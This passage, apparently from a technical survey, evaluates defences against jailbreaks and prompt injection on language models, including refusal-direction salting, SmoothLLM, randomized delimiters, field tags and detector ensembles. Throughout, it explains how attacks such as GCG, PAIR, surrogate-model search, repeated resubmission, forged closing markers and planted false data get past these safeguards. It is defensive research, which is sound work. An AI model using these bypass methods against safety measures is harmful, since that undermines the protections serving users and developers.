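where each $a$ is the model's activation vector for one prompt at a chosen layer. Ball and colleagues found that the suffixes that transferred best were mainly those that pushed the activations furthest away from this direction. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the direction almost unchanged, as Vörös found by tracking it during training, which may help explain why so many jailbreaks survive.

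Salting works as follows:

1. Compute a candidate refusal direction at each layer and at several positions after the prompt. Keep the one that best controls refusal on a separate set of prompts.
2. Assemble a training set, with 90% ordinary conversations and 10% harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection.
3. Fine-tune the model with a loss that has two parts. The first is the usual one, which trains the model to produce the right words, including refusals. The second is a penalty that grows as the activations for harmful requests line up with the refusal direction.
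4. Apply the penalty only at layers 16 to 20, where the activations line up with that direction most closely when the model refuses.

The model should still refuse harmful requests, but with different activations, so a jailbreak that worked by suppressing the old ones should fail.

Vörös's test of salting used 300 GCG jailbreaks per model. Salting reduced their success rate from 100% to 2.75% on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. On LLaMA-2, ordinary fine-tuning or a changed system prompt only reduced it to roughly 40% to 60%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at about 47% for LLaMA-2 and 49% for Vicuna. The jailbreaks and the training data both used AdvBench requests, so the salted models may have seen some of the test requests in training. But the ordinary fine-tuned model had the same training data, so this overlap can't explain why salting worked better.

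### Whether it is a salt

A salt is a value that differs between targets, but the published method doesn't deliberately vary anything between copies. The penalty pushes the model away from one direction, computed from the public base model. Two companies that used the same method and data would compute the same direction, and their models would differ only through incidental randomness in training. Vörös suggests that salting effectively inverts the refusal direction. If so, the new direction would also be the same in every copy.

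*Getting salty with LLMs* (Vörös and Gelman, 2025), an announcement of the work, states that attackers would have to recompute their jailbreaks for each salted copy. The full account doesn't test this. It measures how well jailbreaks transfer from the original model to a salted one, but not between two salted copies, and it reports no new search for jailbreaks on a salted model. An attacker could salt the public model by the same method and search for jailbreaks there. If the resulting jailbreak worked on every salted copy, the cost per target would fall back to 10 cents.

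A developer could probably turn the method into a real salt. Activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, so the developer could draw a random new refusal direction for each customer and train that customer's copy towards it. To test this, the developer could check whether a jailbreak built on several such copies also works on one the attacker has never seen.

The existing results are also limited by their age and scope. Both models date from 2023, and Vörös leaves larger models and other kinds of jailbreak to future work. GCG is also an easy test for a defence meant to stop attacks from transferring, since Tan and colleagues' newer attack survived ordinary fine-tuning far more often than GCG did.

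Tan and colleagues propose a defence in which a secret key differs between copies of a model. Before fine-tuning, the company uses the key to rearrange the base model, reordering the units inside each layer and rescaling parts of the attention mechanism in pairs that cancel out. The rearranged model gives the same answers as the original. After fine-tuning, however, the newer attack's success rate on four models fell from 67%–89% to 18%–31%.

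A change that leaves every answer the same can't stop a jailbreak by itself, so the protection must arise because fine-tuning then alters the model differently. Reordering the units shouldn't cause this, since a unit's place in the order doesn't affect how it is trained. The rescaling is therefore the more likely cause.

Tan and colleagues also tested an attacker who guesses keys and fine-tunes a surrogate with each one. Unlike Vörös's test, this measures transfer between two protected variants. With ten guesses per base model, the best surrogate's jailbreaks succeeded 29.9% of the time, averaged over three base models. At that rate, each target would cost the attacker about 33 cents under the cost model. The attacker seems to have used each surrogate separately, whereas the attacks that beat most of the private variants of Gmail's classifier combined many surrogates.

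### Scrambled copies of the prompt

A developer can also leave the model alone and alter each prompt at random. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to text after noticing that GCG's suffixes are fragile. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random was often enough to make it fail. SmoothLLM works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt, typically ten, and randomly change a share $q$ of the characters in each.
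2. Get the model's answer to each copy.
3. Have an automatic judge score each answer, with $s_j = 1$ if the answer to copy $j$ is a jailbreak and $s_j = 0$ if it isn't.
4. Take a vote, and return a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

The jailbreaks win the vote if

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N} > \gamma,$$

where the threshold $\gamma$ is normally one half. When they win, the system returns a harmful answer, which is odd, because a system that could reliably recognize harmful answers could simply withhold them.

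Without SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and random character swaps. Even two copies, with a tenth of the characters swapped, reduced the rate on Vicuna to 13.9%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent language. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

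Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee for suffixes that are "$k$-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. If one altered copy defeats the jailbreak with probability $\alpha$, the vote defeats it with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Voting over randomly altered copies of a prompt amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. In the SmoothLLM paper's Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the adversarial suffix. Suppose SmoothLLM swaps 16 characters in each copy, about a tenth, and the suffix fails once eight of its characters change. The paper's formula then gives a 78% chance, $\alpha$, that one copy defeats the jailbreak, and a vote of ten defeats it 99.0% of the time. But if a fluent jailbreak survives most typing errors,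 so that $\alpha$ is 30%, the vote defeats it 15% of the time.

The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that fits few attacks other than garbled suffixes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate intended to be more realistic. *CCJA* (2025) found that SmoothLLM counters GCG well but struggles with jailbreaks written in coherent language. Filters that block improbable text have the same weakness. In the tests of *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), such a filter was the best defence against GCG but failed completely against PAIR.

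Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they ran GCG on a differentiable imitation of it and transferred the resulting suffixes to SmoothLLM. These were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence, because a better imitation might have produced a better attack, as happened with the random image transformations. The attack also searched only for garbled suffixes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* therefore uses PAIR for its adaptive tests, since PAIR needs only the defended system's answers.

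Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM puts most of the computing burden on the attacker, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to build a suffix and SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to answer a prompt. But the attacker runs those queries only once, while SmoothLLM adds queries to every prompt from every user. With ten copies of each prompt, the nine extra queries add up to 256,000 after about 28,000 prompts. Altering the text also lowers the quality of answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

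### Asking again

SmoothLLM makes new random changes to a prompt each time a user submits it, so a jailbreak that fails once may succeed when resubmitted. If each submission has a 1% chance of getting through, as in the example above, the chance that at least one of 100 submissions gets through is about 63%.

Language models usually have this weakness even without a randomized defence, because they choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) collected 20 answers to each jailbreak from small language models in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. For a large number of jailbreaks, some answers were safe and others unsafe. Always choosing the most likely word would remove this variation, but then a jailbreak that worked once would work every time.

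### Random markers around untrusted text

Other defences randomize the text around the user's input. They address prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model should treat as data, such as an email it is summarizing. Developers often enclose such text in markers and tell the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in the text, so whatever follows appears to come from the developer.

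Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose the markers at random for each request from a list of 84 pairs, and vary the wording of the instructions too. If there are $n$ pairs, and an attack that guesses wrongly still succeeds with probability $p$, then an attacker who knows the list succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,p.$$

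With 84 pairs and $p$ = 5%, the formula gives a risk of 6.1%. A longer list can't bring it below 5%, so most of the remaining risk doesn't come from guessing the marker. The formula assumes one guess per message. In tests with 1,200 attacks, just under 2% succeeded on each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4% on DeepSeek-V3 and about 8% on Llama 3.

Another weakness of a fixed list is that a marker leaked in one answer may come up again. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate a new pair of markers for every request. When an attacker asked the model to repeat its markers, the model always did, but a leaked marker was useless for the next request.

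The new markers also reduced the success rate of one attack on Llama 3.3 70B from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. Unpredictability probably doesn't explain the improvement on Llama, because the attack was a fixed text and no marker leaked in any of these runs. The new markers are long and labelled "BEGIN" and "END", and Wang and colleagues had found that markers of this kind work best. A developer might get much of the benefit from a single well-designed pair.

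*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) separates these two effects by testing what happens when the attacker knows the random value. The attacks target agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser. The attacker plants false data that looks like part of a trusted record, rather than giving the agent instructions. The defence adds a random six-character tag to the name of each field in a record, or uses random tags to identify the buttons on a web page. The table gives the range of success rates across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

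| Kind of data | No tags | Attacker doesn't know the tag | Attacker knows the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records | 31–43% | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Web pages | 33–100% | 0% | 60–100% |

On web pages, the tag works like a secret key that changes with each use, and the protection disappears if the attacker learns the tag. With structured records, knowing the tag doesn't help the attacker, so something other than its secrecy must stop the attack. The developer also told the models to trust only fields with the right tag, which may have made them read field names more carefully.

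In a wider test of agents using GPT-5.2, random tags reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a fake payment among those it had to total. The agent included the entry even though its tag was wrong.

An attack can succeed without the attacker learning the secret meant to block it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes an example from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard accounts with access codes. One player's input was the words "correct password" in square brackets. It opened 43 accounts, which used 36 different codes between them, because the models accepted a description of the code in place of the code. Varying the codes did not stop this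 attack, but using ordinary software to compare the input with the code would have.

### Several models as checkers

A developer can also have other models check the prompt or the answer. This helps most if the checkers miss different attacks. Dorzhiev and Liu ran three injection detectors on 15 attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard missed four. ProtectAI's detector missed one, so it caught at least three of the four that Prompt Guard missed. Deepset's detector caught all 15 but also flagged 6 of 20 harmless inputs.

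If an input is blocked whenever any detector flags it, the first two together would have missed at most one attack. Neither flagged any of the 20 harmless inputs, but that is too few to rule out frequent false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flags 10% of harmless inputs has about a 12% chance of flagging none of 20. The test also used a fixed collection of attacks, so it doesn't show how the pair would do against someone searching for an input that gets past both.

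Checkers that work differently can still miss the same attacks. In the tests with false data, Prompt Guard 2 scanned the agent's inputs, and another checker, AlignmentCheck, looked for signs that the agent had departed from its task. Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 and referred the other 14 to a person, but identified the real problem in only one. The attacks contained no instructions and didn't change what the agent was trying to do, so they lacked the signs that the two checkers were built to detect.

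Another option is to pick one of several models at random to answer each request, but this can be worse than always using the best one. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) gave identical prompt injections to models from three companies. Claude refused all 26 it received and GPT-5.6 refused all 30, while earlier GPT models complied in 18 of 36 cases and Gemini models in 27 of 36. Choosing between Claude and those Gemini models by coin toss would let through about 37% of these attacks, while Claude alone let through none. Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition for mixing two classifiers also implies that a mixture can't beat a model that resists every attack. A company that changes its provider or model version can change its failure rate without changing its own code, so it needs to test again after every such change.

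### A small model that answers first

Cai and colleagues make use of transfer instead of trying to prevent it. If a jailbreak for a large model also works on a small one, the small model can serve as a cheap warning system:

1. A small draft model writes 20 answers to the user's prompt.
2. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard 2, reads the prompt with each draft and labels it safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe, meaning at least four of the 20, the system refuses the prompt.
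4. Otherwise the large model answers. Users never see the drafts.

The small draft models in the main tests had 125 and 135 million parameters, while two of the three large models had 70 billion or more. Ordinary prompts almost never led to unsafe drafts, so even a few unsafe drafts were a useful sign of a jailbreak. This means a jailbreak can be detected even if it works on the small model only some of the time.

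With the better draft model, the system missed on average 57% fewer GCG jailbreaks than LlamaGuard reading only the prompt, and 8% fewer from AutoDAN, which produces more fluent text. It also missed 17% fewer jailbreaks on average than LlamaGuard reading the large model's finished answer, but the standard deviation was 45%, which implies it did worse in some set-ups. Its main advantage is speed. Detecting AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3 70B took less than a second instead of 101.6 seconds, because the large model didn't have to write an answer first. The system accepted 98% of ordinary prompts, the same as LlamaGuard alone, but these were everyday writing and reasoning tasks. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects might cause more false alarms.

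This approach needs the two models to share weaknesses, unlike a diverse ensemble, which needs models with different weaknesses. It should be best at catching jailbreaks that work on many models, which are also the ones most worth reusing. An attacker who knows about the draft model will look for a prompt that affects only the large one. Cai and colleagues argue that such a prompt is hard to find because the two models use different tokenizers, but GCG suffixes have transferred between models with different tokenizers.

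The difference in ability between the models may be a bigger problem. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) got past the lightweight filters on several commercial chatbots, including Gemini and Grok, by exploiting the fact that a filter has fewer computing resources than the model it protects. A draft model with 125 million parameters may likewise fail to understand a request that the large model can follow, and so write 20 harmless answers to it.
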